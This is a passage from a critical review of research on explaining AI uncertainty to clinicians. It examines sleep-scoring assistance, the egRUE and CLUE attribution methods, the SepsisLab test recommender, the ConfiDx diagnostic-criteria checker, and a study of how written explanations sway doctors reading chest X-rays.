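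Each time, the AI was a "black box" for one patient and transparent for the other. The black box showed only the stretches where an arousal probably began. The transparent version added a confidence score for each moment, the threshold for making a suggestion, the most likely starting point, and feature attributions.

The transparent version therefore combined a confidence score with an explanation of the prediction, but did not explain why the system was uncertain. The explanations also did not match the criteria scorers use. The guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the EEG, whereas the model's most influential channels were abdominal breathing movements, pulse and chest movements. A scorer who learned that breathing had contributed to a suggestion still had to check the EEG to see whether the suggested arousal met the definition.

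Kraft and colleagues judged the results against two standards. The first was the original clinical scoring, done by one expert per patient and taken from the same collection as the AI's training data. The second was a consensus they built from that scoring and the participants' unaided marks. The table shows average F1 scores for the two patients whose recordings the participants first marked unaided.

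| | Against the original scoring | Against the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Scorers alone | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Scorers after checking with AI | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| AI alone | 0.70 | 0.51 |

With the AI's help, scorers agreed more with the expert whose scoring style the AI had learned, but their agreement with the consensus did not improve. They found an average of 64 of the 76 consensus arousals, up from 53, but their false marks rose from 61 to 90. They added many of the AI's suggestions and rarely removed marks of their own. One scorer's missed arousals fell from 20 to one, while her false marks rose from 156 to 236.

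Kraft and colleagues conclude that the scorers could not, on average, reliably tell the AI's correct suggestions from its incorrect ones. The comparison slightly favours unaided work, because each scorer's unaided marks helped form the consensus. The consensus is also shaky, since the scorers agreed only slightly more than expected by chance.

The abstract reports that transparency improved performance by about 30% when scorers used the AI as a later check. This figure comes from dividing the scorers' F1 score by the AI's own score on the same recording.

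| | Scorers with AI | AI alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later check, transparent | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Later check, black box | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| From the start, transparent | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| From the start, black box | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

In the later check, the scorers' own F1 score was about 13% higher with the transparent version. The ratio shows a larger advantage, 30%, because the AI did worse on the patient used for that version, which makes the scorers look better by comparison. When scorers had help from the start, their F1 score was lower with the transparent version. The ratio was higher, but not significantly.

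The study also paired each condition with one patient, who was the same for every scorer. Kraft and colleagues varied the order of the conditions, but any difference between transparent and black-box help could still come from the difference between the two patients. Dividing by the AI's score corrects for recordings that are hard for the AI, which are not always the ones that are hard for people. If the researchers had rotated the patients among the conditions, they could have separated the effect of the type of help from the effect of the patient.

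Timing made the clearest difference to the total number of arousals, which doctors use to calculate how many times per hour a patient's sleep is interrupted. Scorers tended to count too few, and the shortfall was about 24 percentage points smaller with the later check than with help from the start. The shortfall was smallest with the transparent later check (14%) and largest with black-box help from the start (43%).

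A count can improve without the scoring getting better. If a recording contains 100 arousals and a scorer finds 60, she can add 20 real ones and 20 false ones from the AI's suggestions and reach exactly 100. The AI tended to suggest too many arousals, so adding its suggestions to a cautious scorer's marks would bring the total closer to the original count even if she chose poorly among them. Neither kind of later check significantly improved on the same scorers' unaided counts for the same recordings.

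There is still a good reason to let clinicians finish their own reading before they see the AI's. A technologist can then compare her independent judgment with the system's and look again where they disagree. In Schaekermann's experiment, the assistant suggested a label and the experts revised it, so they saw the arguments alongside an answer that was already on the screen. The arguments might affect a technologist differently if she had chosen Wake before reading the case for N1.

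The later check and the transparent version both took longer. Seven of the eight scorers said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none. They strongly favoured transparency, but most preferred to have the AI's help from the start.

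## Uncertainty traced to single features of a case

In the arousal study by Kraft and colleagues, the feature attributions showed which channels contributed to each suggestion, but not which ones made the model uncertain. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) applies feature attribution to the uncertainty itself. Its method, egRUE (Expected Gradients Reconstruction Uncertainty Estimate), calculates an uncertainty score for a case and divides it among the case's features, such as a patient's age or the pixels of an image.

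### How egRUE divides the score

A neural network converts its input into internal numbers and makes its prediction from them. To use egRUE, developers train a second network, called a decoder, to reconstruct the original input from the same numbers. They can do this without changing the first network or its training, according to *Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group.

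The idea is that both networks learn from the same cases. If a new patient resembles those cases, the decoder should reconstruct her record well and the prediction should be reliable. If she doesn't, both networks should do worse. For a feature *j* with actual value *x<sub>j</sub>* and reconstructed value *x̂<sub>j</sub>*, the reconstruction error is

$$\varepsilon_j = |x_j - \hat{x}_j| .$$

An earlier version of the method, called RUE, simply adds up the errors. Wang and colleagues argue that some features matter more than others, so egRUE weights each error by the feature's importance to the prediction. It measures importance with expected gradients, a feature attribution method that compares the patient with a sample of training cases. For each feature, the method multiplies the difference between the patient and the sampled case by the model's sensitivity to that feature, then averages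 over the sample. If *φ<sub>j</sub>* is the result,

$$w_j = \frac{|\phi_j|}{\sum_k |\phi_k|}, \qquad c_j = w_j\,\varepsilon_j, \qquad \text{score} = \sum_j c_j .$$

The contributions *c<sub>j</sub>* are the explanation, and their sum is the score. The weights add up to 1, so the score is an average error that counts important features more heavily. Unlike a confidence score, it rises with uncertainty. It is not a probability, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of error.

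Here is the calculation for an invented patient with two features.

| | Reconstruction error | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Feature B | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Score | | | 0.50 |

Feature A accounts for 90% of the uncertainty. If the two weights were swapped, so that the model relied mainly on feature B, each feature would contribute 0.15 and the score would fall to 0.30, even though the reconstruction errors would be the same.

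A feature the model doesn't use contributes nothing, however unusual its value. This keeps irrelevant details out of the explanation, but it also hides cases where the model should have used the feature and didn't. The contributions also have no sign, so a clinician can't tell from them which diagnosis a feature supports.

### A false alarm about lung cancer

Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a man whom their model wrongly classified as having lung cancer. The data came from a health study in Singapore in which fewer than 2% of participants had the disease. The man is 71, smokes, drinks alcohol and has a body mass index (BMI) of 17.7. His uncertainty score is 0.916, of which the method attributes 0.48 to "Smoker", 0.24 to his sex, 0.11 to alcohol and 0.07 to his age. All the other features together contribute less than 0.02.

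An oncologist commented, "The binary feature 'Smoker' is insufficient. We must know how much he smokes." egRUE could not have made this useful suggestion, because the model had only a yes or no for smoking and egRUE can't identify information that was never part of the input. Another doctor could look at the same 0.48 and wonder whether the man had recently quit, or whether someone had ticked the wrong box. Other researchers have built systems that identify the missing test.

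It is also hard to tell whether 0.48 is unusual, because the paper doesn't give a typical contribution for smokers. Suppose 30% of the participants smoke, and the model's internal numbers contain no information about which ones do. The decoder might then guess 0.3 for everyone, which gives an error of 0.7 for every smoker and 0.3 for every non-smoker. If the model also relied heavily on smoking, "Smoker" would be near the top of the list for every smoker, including those whose diagnosis was clear.

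The man's BMI of 17.7 contributed 0.00. Wang and colleagues describe this BMI as good, but it is below 18.5, the usual cut-off for underweight. Unexplained weight loss can be a sign of cancer, so a doctor might find this the most worrying value in the record. A contribution of zero only means that the decoder reconstructed the value well, that the model gave it little weight, or both.

### Changing the case until the model is certain

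A different approach is to find a similar case about which the model would be certain. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, do this with a generative model, which learns to produce realistic inputs. Starting from an uncertain case *x*<sub>0</sub>, their method, CLUE, searches the inputs that the generator can produce for an *x* that minimises

$$H(x) + d(x, x_0),$$

where *H* is the model's uncertainty about *x* and *d* measures how far *x* is from the original. The features that changed are the explanation. For the man in Singapore, CLUE might return a similar man who doesn't smoke. This describes the model's behaviour and does not recommend a test or treatment.

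CLUE can use entropy as its measure of uncertainty, so it can explain a case whose features are all familiar but point to different diagnoses. For the X-ray that could show pneumonia or heart failure, it might return a version with a normal heart and no fluid, which the model would be certain shows pneumonia. A follow-up paper, *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021), generates several alternatives for the same case. One might remove the patchy shadow, leaving only the signs of heart failure. Together, the two versions would come close to an ambiguity explanation, although a clinician would still have to put the difference into words.

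Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE with machine-learning graduate students, on data about law school applicants and criminal reoffending. Each question showed one case the model was uncertain about and one it was certain about. The students then predicted whether the model would be certain about a third case. Ten students took each of four versions of the test, which differed in how the researchers chose the certain case.

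| Source of the certain case | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% |
| Chosen by a person | 62% |
| Chosen at random | 62% |
| Simple linear method | 53% |

The questions had right and wrong answers, so this is good evidence that CLUE helped the students understand when the model was uncertain. It doesn't show whether CLUE would help a doctor make a diagnosis. The linear method's result is a warning, because students who saw its explanations did worse than those who saw a random case.

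Wang and colleagues say that egRUE stays faithful to the patient's own data because it doesn't need a generative model. When Antorán and colleagues used a weak generator, CLUE highlighted features that the generator could not reproduce, even though these were unrelated to the predictive model's uncertainty. However, egRUE does need a decoder, which can cause a similar problem.

### Five experts and nine blood cells

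To test whether egRUE's explanations help, Wang and colleagues asked five medical experts to judge a model's labels for nine images of blood cells. The experts first saw each image with its label and uncertainty score, and said how much they agreed with the label. They then saw the explanation and said whether it had increased, decreased or not changed their confidence in the label, and why.

In one example from the paper, the model gets a cell wrong, and the explanation highlights the cell's nucleus. The nucleus is indented, which is unusual for a mature neutrophil (a common white blood cell) but typical of an immature cell. The highlight shows only where to look, so the expert has to work out why that feature matters, as the oncologist did with smoking.

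There were three images in each of three categories, which gives 15 responses per category. The study did not include the remaining combination.

| Label | Uncertainty score | Confidence after seeing the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Low | Tended to rise |
| Wrong | High | Tended to fall |
| Wrong | Low | Mixed, with a rise in 4 of 15 responses |
| Right | High | Not tested |

Before they saw any explanation, the experts agreed with the wrong labels in 12 of 30 responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent overreliance. But half of the wrong labels had low uncertainty scores, which gave the experts a reason to accept them, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 12 agreements involved those labels. If all 12 did, the experts rejected every wrong label with a high score, and the scores worked as well as they could. If only six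 did, the high scores made no difference.

The experts also never judged labels without a score, so the study can't show whether the scores reduced overreliance. Without scores, agreement might have been 20 out of 30 or the same 12.

The first two categories seem to support the abstract's claim that the explanations "improve calibrated trust over uncertainty scores alone", but in both the score already pointed the right way. An expert who sees a high uncertainty score and then sees part of the cell highlighted as uncertain gets the same warning twice. She also has more time to look at the cell, which might be enough for her to notice that the label is wrong.

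The wrong labels with low scores are a harder test, because an expert who trusted the score would accept them. Here the explanations sometimes raised the experts' confidence, the opposite of the intended effect. In all four responses where this happened, the experts said that the explanation matched their own sources of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues seem to find this reassuring, even though the experts had become more confident in wrong labels. The experts may have thought that a system that picked out the same difficulties as they did was competent. That could make them trust the system more in general, but it is a poor reason to believe a particular label.

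The study did not test right labels with high scores, the combination in which explanations are most likely to make clinicians doubt a right label. A hospital would want to know whether this happens. If the explanations reduce confidence whenever they come with a high score, they would look helpful in this study but do harm elsewhere. Also, six of the nine labels were wrong, far more than in normal use, so the experts may have become suspicious of the system.

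Five experts and three images per category are too few to support firm conclusions. Even if the 30 responses to wrong labels had been independent, agreement in 12 of them would be compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 58%. They were not independent, because each expert gave six. One unusually difficult cell could also have changed the result for its whole category.

The study also relied on the experts' own reports of their confidence, and they gave no final diagnosis that the researchers could check. The researchers asked directly whether the explanation had influenced that confidence, which may have encouraged the experts to report a change. In a stronger test, each expert would see cells in random order, some with a score alone, some with a score and the real explanation, and some with a score and a highlight on a random part of the image. Like the random arguments in Schaekermann's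 sleep experiment, the random highlights would test whether the content of the explanation matters.

### Unfamiliar features and doubtful diagnoses

Reconstruction error measures how unfamiliar a feature is to the decoder, which isn't always the reason a diagnosis is in doubt. The method is best suited to a case like the X-ray from an unfamiliar machine, because the decoder would probably reconstruct that image badly and the uncertainty score would rise.

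The reconstruction score is less suited to an ambiguous X-ray. If the training data include many patients with both a patchy shadow and an enlarged heart, the decoder may reconstruct the image almost perfectly. The score would then be close to zero even if the model assigned pneumonia and heart failure a probability of 50% each.

The results of Wang and colleagues are consistent with this. On retinal scans, egRUE was better at recognising images from outside the training data than at recognising errors. It scored unfamiliar images higher than familiar ones in 96–100% of pairs, and wrong predictions higher than right ones in 79%.

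Even the 79% may partly reflect unfamiliarity, because the researchers added 618 scans from another collection to the 1,000 original test scans. For blood cells, where the figure was 93%, half of the test images came from another collection. Suppose a model is right on 95% of the original images and 40% of the added ones, in a test set with equal numbers of each. A detector that recognised only which collection an image came from would rank a wrong prediction above a right one about 81% of the time, counting ties as half, but it would be useless for finding errors within either collection.

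On the two datasets of patient records, which had no such additions, egRUE detected errors about as well as entropy did. For lung cancer, egRUE scored 84% and entropy 81%, a small difference compared with the variation between repeated runs. For colorectal cancer, both scored 81%. So on patient records, egRUE's main advantage over entropy is that it breaks uncertainty down by feature.

The paper also offers a proof that the score sets upper and lower limits on the prediction error. The proof assumes linear networks whose layers can be run backwards without loss, and the networks doctors use generally don't meet these conditions. It also implies that a perfectly reconstructed case always gets a perfect prediction. This can't be true if two patients have identical records but only one has cancer, because the model must give both the same prediction. For egRUE, calculating the upper limit involves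 dividing by the smallest feature weight, so there is no upper limit if any feature has a weight of zero.

Xu, Wang and Fan (2026), who later co-developed egRUE, described a more practical problem with RUE in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation under Distribution Shift via Difference Reconstruction*. A network discards details it doesn't need for its prediction, so the decoder can't restore them, even for images from the training data. Reconstruction error therefore combines real uncertainty with lost information. In their example, doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc and cup, the bright round area of a retinal photograph, but the RUE map highlights blood vessels. The vessels are hard to reconstruct but do not make the diagnosis uncertain.

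The weights in egRUE should help with the vessels, because the model presumably gives the vessels little importance. But they don't help when the decoder struggles with an important feature. In the example with two features, feature A had an error of 0.6 and contributed 0.45, while feature B contributed 0.05. If the decoder always misses A by about 0.55, even in straightforward cases, only 0.05 of A's error is unusual for this patient, and that part contributes only 0.0375. If the decoder normally gets B right, B better explains why this patient is different, even though egRUE assigns A a much larger contribution.

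Xu and colleagues propose training two decoders that work from different layers of the network and measuring the difference between their reconstructions. Much of the lost information is missing from both, so it should largely cancel out. In their examples, the new maps highlight the optic disc and cup instead of the vessels. But the measured gain was small. In one test of recognising photographs from another glaucoma collection, the new method scored 0.87 and a single decoder 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

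A low score doesn't prove that a case is familiar, either. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) warns that networks trained to reconstruct their inputs can sometimes reconstruct unusual inputs well. Wrong labels with low scores, like those in the blood-cell study, could come from unusual cells that the decoder happened to reconstruct well, or from common cells that look like another type.

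Wang and colleagues tested the explanations without clinicians by retraining the model on the colorectal cancer data after removing the features that egRUE rated most uncertain. This model generally predicted cancer better than one retrained without the features that RUE picked. They take this as evidence that egRUE identifies the sources of uncertainty more accurately. However, a method could also pass this test by picking features that don't help predict cancer, since removing them wouldn't hurt performance.

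A more direct test is to increase the model's uncertainty in a controlled way and measure whether the attributions respond. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) includes this test in its framework for evaluating methods that attribute uncertainty to features. In medicine, researchers could blur one part of a blood-cell image and see whether the explanation highlights that part.

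Schiller and colleagues tested their framework on data about wine and handwritten digits, using methods other than egRUE. They found little agreement between methods and concluded that no single measure is enough to judge an explanation's quality. They also warn that an explanation that doesn't reflect the model's real uncertainty can mislead the people who review its output. For instance, a haematologist might study a highlighted nucleus when the model's uncertainty came from how the laboratory had stained the slide.

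## Uncertainty explained as missing information

egRUE can't show a clinician which test is missing, but two other research systems are designed to point out missing information. SepsisLab recommends laboratory tests for patients who may be developing sepsis, and ConfiDx points out which diagnostic criteria a patient's notes don't meet.

### A risk score that clinicians ignored

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. It can kill within hours, but a blood culture, the standard test, takes at least eight hours. Doctors therefore often have to decide on treatment with little information.

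Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed five physicians and a nurse at one hospital whose record system already calculated a sepsis risk score. All six ignored it. They complained that it came hours too late, raised too many false alarms and didn't help them decide what to do next. One doubted that a score of 10% or 90% would change the decision. The software also listed how much each factor contributed to the score, but only one of the six knew about this list.

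The clinicians wanted help earlier, while they were still gathering information. One physician wanted to be "better at knowing what to order and when". The researchers designed SepsisLab to meet this request.

### How SepsisLab ranks tests

SepsisLab predicts the risk that a patient will develop sepsis within four hours. In *SepsisLab*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a version that uses 26 vital signs and laboratory values and updates the prediction every hour. When a patient arrives, her pulse and blood pressure are available at once, but most laboratory values are missing. The software estimates each missing value from the rest of her data and calculates a standard deviation that indicates how far off the estimate could be.

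The uncertainty in these estimates carries over to the predicted risk. If the risk were a simple weighted sum of the values, and the errors in the estimates were independent, its variance would be

$$U = \sum_i w_i^2 \sigma_i^2 ,$$

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is how strongly the prediction depends on test *i* and *σ<sub>i</sub>* is the standard deviation of the estimate. The full formula adds terms for correlated tests, and for a neural network it replaces *w<sub>i</sub>* with the model's local sensitivity to that value. A test therefore ranks highly if its result is hard to guess and the prediction depends on it. egRUE multiplies two similar quantities, but here the clinician can remove the largest term by ordering the test.

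Zhang and colleagues' software simulates 500 possible results for each missing test and calculates how widely the predicted risk would still vary after each result. It then ranks the tests by how much they reduce that variation on average. The screen shows the predicted risk as a line with a shaded range, next to the five highest-ranked tests. Clinicians can select one or more tests to preview their likely effect on the range before ordering any.

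### One patient

In an invented example, a woman arrives with a fever and a fast pulse, and the system puts her risk of sepsis at 45%. Three results are missing: lactate, which can rise when tissues lack oxygen; creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail; and the white cell count. An error of one standard deviation in the estimated lactate would change the predicted risk by 12 percentage points, compared with 4 points for creatinine and 3 for the white cell count.

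The standard deviation of her predicted risk is √(12² + 4² + 3²) = 13 points. If the shaded range extends two standard deviations either way, it runs from 19% to 71%.

| Tests ordered | Remaining standard deviation | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 points | 52 points |
| Lactate | 5 points | 20 points |
| Creatinine | 12.4 points | 49 points |
| White cell count | 12.6 points | 51 points |
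| Lactate and creatinine | 3 points | 12 points |

SepsisLab would recommend lactate first. If the result is high and raises her risk to 63%, the new range is 53–73%. If it is low and lowers it to 33%, the range is 23–43%. The doctor knows before the test roughly how wide the new range will be, but not where it will lie.

She could easily mistake the preview for a forecast. Averaged over all the possible results, the risk has to stay at 45%, because otherwise the system should have given a different figure at the start. One physician in the study imagined seeing a patient's score go from 5 to 15 with the suggested result and called this "more meaningful information than just a score". If he took the hypothetical result as a forecast, he was relying on evidence that nobody had collected.

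### Simulated test orders

Yin and colleagues tested the recommendations on stored records from three sources. They hid the laboratory results, revealed only those the software selected, and measured how often it predicted a higher risk for a patient who later developed sepsis than for one who didn't.

| | 8% of results, chosen at random | 8% of results, chosen by SepsisLab | All recorded results |
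|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (US database) | 78.5% | 83.5% | 83.7% |
| AmsterdamUMCdb (Dutch database) | 79.3% | 84.0% | 84.9% |
| Ohio State University hospital | 81.1% | 92.9% | 93.4% |

The model did almost as well with a few well-chosen results as with the complete record. Zhang and colleagues found the same with their version, which was right for 79% of pairs when it had no laboratory results, 89% when it had about a tenth of them and 90% when it had all of them.

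The simulation by Yin and colleagues has a serious weakness. If the software chose a test that the patient hadn't had at that time, the researchers entered an estimate based on her other data as if it were the result. The predicted range would then narrow although nobody had learned anything new about the patient. Also, the real results came from tests that doctors had thought worth ordering, so the simulation can't show how useful the recommendations would be for tests that doctors had decided against.

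### What the six clinicians said

Zhang and colleagues showed the prototype to the same six clinicians in sessions of about 30 minutes. The researchers loaded data from ten patients, five of whom had developed sepsis, and asked the clinicians to think aloud as they explored the screen.

All six participants liked the recommendations and said they would use them when considering tests. The nurse thought they would be more useful in intensive care than the existing alert, because "it's telling you something". Others said the preview helped them understand how the model worked. Two said they felt less in competition with the software under the new design, since it left the final decision to them. Participants also worried about the reliability of a more complex model, and one warned against showing too much information at once.

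This is good evidence that the recommendations suit how these clinicians work. It doesn't show that the clinicians would order better tests or diagnose sepsis sooner, because the study measured neither. The participants had already rejected the older score, and SepsisLab included the features they had asked for, so a favourable response was likely. They saw the forecast, range and recommendations together, and none tried a version with only the range.

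The study didn't check whether the clinicians could read the range, and most of the nurse planners in the study by Rollwagen and colleagues could not. Zhang and colleagues chose this format partly because earlier research found that people trust it, though they acknowledge that other formats lead to more accurate judgments of risk. They argue that clinicians only need to see relative risk on this screen. But a display that people trust more without understanding it better could increase overreliance.

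One physician said that if the model needed certain tests, "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs". His enthusiasm points to a similar problem. Doctors should order tests because they could help the patient, and a test the model needs may not help the patient.

### Checking a note against diagnostic criteria

*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ConfiDx, a set of language models that read clinical notes. The paper defines a diagnosis as uncertain when the note doesn't contain enough evidence to meet the official criteria for the disease. This definition doesn't depend on the model's confidence, which the researchers consider an unreliable guide to whether the model is right.

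In one example, a note suggests acute liver failure. One criterion for that diagnosis is that the patient has no history of cirrhosis (scarring of the liver), and the note doesn't establish this. The patient could therefore have long-standing cirrhosis that has suddenly worsened, which requires different treatment. An ordinary language model got the diagnosis wrong, while ConfiDx got it right and identified the unmet criterion.

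Zhou and colleagues trained four existing open models, each with 70 billion parameters, on four tasks:

- name the most likely disease;
- list the evidence in the note that supports it;
- decide whether the evidence is sufficient;
- if it isn't, explain which criteria are unmet.

The training set contained 17,057 hospital notes, half of them complete and half with evidence missing. To create uncertain examples, the researchers masked some of the evidence in notes that met the criteria. Language models did most of the annotation, and medical experts checked the results, including whether the most likely diagnosis stayed the same after masking.

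These artificial gaps differ from those in everyday notes, where a doctor may skip a test because the diagnosis is obvious without it, or may know the result and not write it down. In the training data, the missing evidence had existed and the original diagnosis was still correct, whereas a real patient with an unmet criterion may turn out to have a different disease.

### How well ConfiDx finds and explains gaps

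Zhou and colleagues tested ConfiDx on new notes about diseases in its training data, notes from another hospital, and notes about six diseases that were not in the training data. The table shows ranges across the four models where the paper gives them, and averages otherwise.

| | Untrained models | ConfiDx, same diseases | ConfiDx, other hospital | ConfiDx, new diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain notes recognised | 6% at best | 59–66% | 50% | 47% |
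| Missing evidence explained correctly | 2% | 21–25% | 16% | 14–19% |

Training made the models much better at recognising uncertain notes. The untrained models almost always treated the evidence as sufficient. The best version of ConfiDx recognised about two thirds of the uncertain notes but, judging by its other published scores, also wrongly flagged about 20% of the complete ones.

A hospital would see more false warnings than this suggests if fewer than half its notes had gaps. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey in which 13.6% of primary care visits had missing clinical information. If the same share of 1,000 notes were uncertain, and ConfiDx performed as well as in the test, it would correctly flag about 90 notes and wrongly flag about 170, so about a third of its warnings would be right.

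Its explanations were much weaker than its warnings. Even the best version correctly explained only a quarter of the missing evidence in notes about familiar diseases. Physicians rated 100 explanations from each of two versions and gave about half of them 2 or less out of 5. A clinician who followed these explanations would often look for the wrong evidence, even when the note was incomplete.

ConfiDx also outperformed five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, on published case reports. On the 20 reports from one archive, it judged whether the evidence was sufficient with 80–90% accuracy, compared with 45–65% for the larger models. Each report accounts for five percentage points, and the larger models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how ConfiDx compares with current models.

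### Clinicians with and without ConfiDx

Zhou and colleagues then used 200 stored notes about the six new diseases to test whether ConfiDx could help clinicians. One group had two experts, from hepatology and emergency medicine, and another had cardiologists. The clinicians first agreed on a diagnosis. The researchers gave this diagnosis to ConfiDx, which produced its own assessment, and the clinicians reconsidered the case after seeing that assessment.

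ConfiDx alone did worse than the clinicians on all four tasks. But with its help, the first group improved by 10.7% at recognising uncertainty, 14.6% at explaining the diagnosis and 26.3% at explaining the uncertainty. Their diagnoses did not become substantially more accurate.

The gains are encouraging because they suggest that clinicians can pick out useful points from a system that is often wrong. However, the clinicians were rereading the note when they used ConfiDx, and the study had no group that reread it without ConfiDx. The scoring also counted a note as uncertain if it didn't meet the written criteria, so a hepatologist who reasonably considered the diagnosis clear would have scored worse than one who adopted ConfiDx's stricter standard. Some of the improvement may therefore come from rereading the note or from learning the study's definition of uncertainty.

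The paper also compares the first group's initial diagnoses with ConfiDx's.

| | ConfiDx agreed | ConfiDx disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts right | 148 | 14 |
| Experts wrong | 10 | 28 |

The experts were right in 94% of the cases where ConfiDx agreed with them and wrong in two thirds of the cases where it disagreed. Disagreement was therefore a useful reason to reconsider, but it didn't lead to many more correct diagnoses. Either the experts tended to keep their original answers, or ConfiDx often proposed a different wrong answer.

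Zhou and colleagues conclude that ConfiDx used the experts' diagnoses as a reference and did not just repeat them. But it must have relied on them heavily, because it agreed with 148 of the experts' 162 correct diagnoses, yet diagnosed only 26–29% of the new diseases correctly on its own. In a clinic, the quality of its explanations would also depend on the clinician's first diagnosis, because a wrong diagnosis could lead it to check the wrong criteria.

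### What a clinician can do with each explanation

A clinician who sees "acute liver failure, 60%" has no particular reason to ask about cirrhosis. If she learns that the note doesn't rule out cirrhosis, she can ask the patient or look for an old scan, or she may already know the answer. She can also read the note to check whether the information is really missing.

SepsisLab's main strength is that it shows how much each missing test result matters, which ConfiDx doesn't do for unmet criteria. The doctor treating the woman with a fever can see that lactate would narrow the range far more than creatinine, and can decide whether creatinine is worth measuring. But SepsisLab can only recommend tests from its fixed list so, like egRUE, it can't suggest anything its developers left out. ConfiDx can flag anything in the criteria, including a detail of the patient's history.

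Neither system provides a full ambiguity explanation, although ConfiDx comes closer when it names an alternative such as worsening cirrhosis.

### When more information does not help

A test can make a prediction more certain without affecting treatment. If the doctor would give antibiotics at any risk above 15%, she should immediately treat the woman whose range is 19–71%. The woman's risk would probably stay above 15% whether her lactate was high or low. SepsisLab would still put lactate first, because it ranks tests by how much they reduce uncertainty, not by whether they could change a decision.

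Waiting for a test result could also do harm. Most results at the Ohio State hospital take up to 30–60 minutes, and Yin and colleagues cite research suggesting that diagnosing sepsis an hour earlier improves the chance of survival by 4%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ordering every test would be "too costly and inhumane", but their ranking doesn't account for each test's cost, delay or discomfort. A better ranking would weigh these against the chance that the result changes treatment.

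Some test results are also less informative than the model's range implies. *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* notes that lactate and other common blood markers have limited value for diagnosing sepsis, and that no objective gold standard exists. The range in Zhang and colleagues' version reflects only the missing values, so if the model has learned the wrong relationship between lactate and sepsis, a lactate test will narrow the range around the wrong risk.

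Other cases stay ambiguous even when every result is in. For the patient whose X-ray and borderline blood results support both pneumonia and heart failure, there may be no missing test to recommend. A patient with complete data could also have a predicted sepsis risk of 50% with almost no range around it. SepsisLab might still suggest more tests, because the version by Zhang and colleagues does so whenever the entropy of the predicted risk exceeds 0.25, which covers every risk between about 7% and 93%, however complete the data. The doctor could then keep ordering tests when asking a colleague would help more.

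Written criteria don't cover every disease well. Zhou and colleagues excluded diseases without clear criteria and those with fewer than two rules, which left 18 diseases from three specialties. Many patients also don't fit the standard description of their disease. Some people with sepsis, for example, suddenly develop organ failure without apparent signs of infection. A system that checks a note against criteria would correctly report that the evidence is incomplete, but the patient could die if a doctor waited for the missing sign.

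### Use in live care

Zhang and colleagues evaluated a prototype that was not connected to the hospital's record system. Yin and colleagues reported in 2024 that SepsisLab was deployed within the record system at the Ohio State hospital, but their paper contains no results from patient care. They were still recruiting clinicians to evaluate the system's usability and effect on clinical outcomes. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis*, a review, reports that few studies in the field follow new patients or cover several hospitals.

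ConfiDx is further from clinical use. The clinicians in its study worked only with stored notes, so they couldn't question the patient, order the missing test or find out whether the result would have settled the diagnosis.

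## Written explanations that persuade clinicians of wrong advice

The clinicians who used ConfiDx had to work out themselves which of its explanations were wrong. The main objection to replacing confidence scores with written explanations is that clinicians may not always manage this. Unlike a score of 60%, a written explanation gives them an argument to believe. A paragraph that locates a shadow on an X-ray, describes it and names a disease reads like a colleague's report, and a language model can write one as easily for a wrong diagnosis as for a right one.

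Researchers have tested this objection mostly with explanations that give reasons for one answer. The results apply only indirectly to ambiguity explanations, which give reasons for at least two.

### Four displays for chest X-rays

For *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students, mainly through networks in the UK and Romania. All had some training in reading chest X-rays, but none was a fully trained radiologist. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present.

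Participants saw 20 X-rays with the AI's suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map added, 20 with a written explanation added and 20 with both. The researchers told them that each set came from a different AI system, but the same system produced all the suggestions, and 70% of the suggestions in each set were right.

The system chose a finding and then wrote reasons for it. It had learned to do this from radiologists' reports, so its text could mention size, location and degree of certainty, as a radiologist's would.

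Three experienced radiologists judged whether each suggestion was right and rated how correct its explanation was from 1 to 7. If the suggestion was wrong, they rated how correctly the explanation pointed out features that would be relevant to it. An explanation could therefore be rated good or poor whether or not the suggestion was right. The table shows one example of each combination, where "good" means a rating in the upper half.

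| AI's suggestion | Explanation | Example | Effect on participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Good | Pneumonia | High accuracy, especially with text |
| Right | Poor | Aspiration (inhaled food or fluid) | Less accurate than with no explanation |
| Wrong | Poor | Atelectasis (collapse of part of the lung) | The explanation helped them spot the error |
| Wrong | Good | Alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs) | The explanation misled them into agreeing |

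When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with a text explanation alone than with text and a heat map, or about one extra mistake for every 14 wrong suggestions. They were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with a heat map alone. When the text was one of the better-rated explanations, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong suggestion than with no explanation.

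But when the suggestion was right and the explanation was poor, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heat map, because they were more willing to agree despite the flaws. Text made agreement more likely in both situations, and the gains and losses cancelled out. Accuracy over all 80 X-rays didn't differ significantly between the four displays, so a study that reported only average accuracy would have missed the problem.

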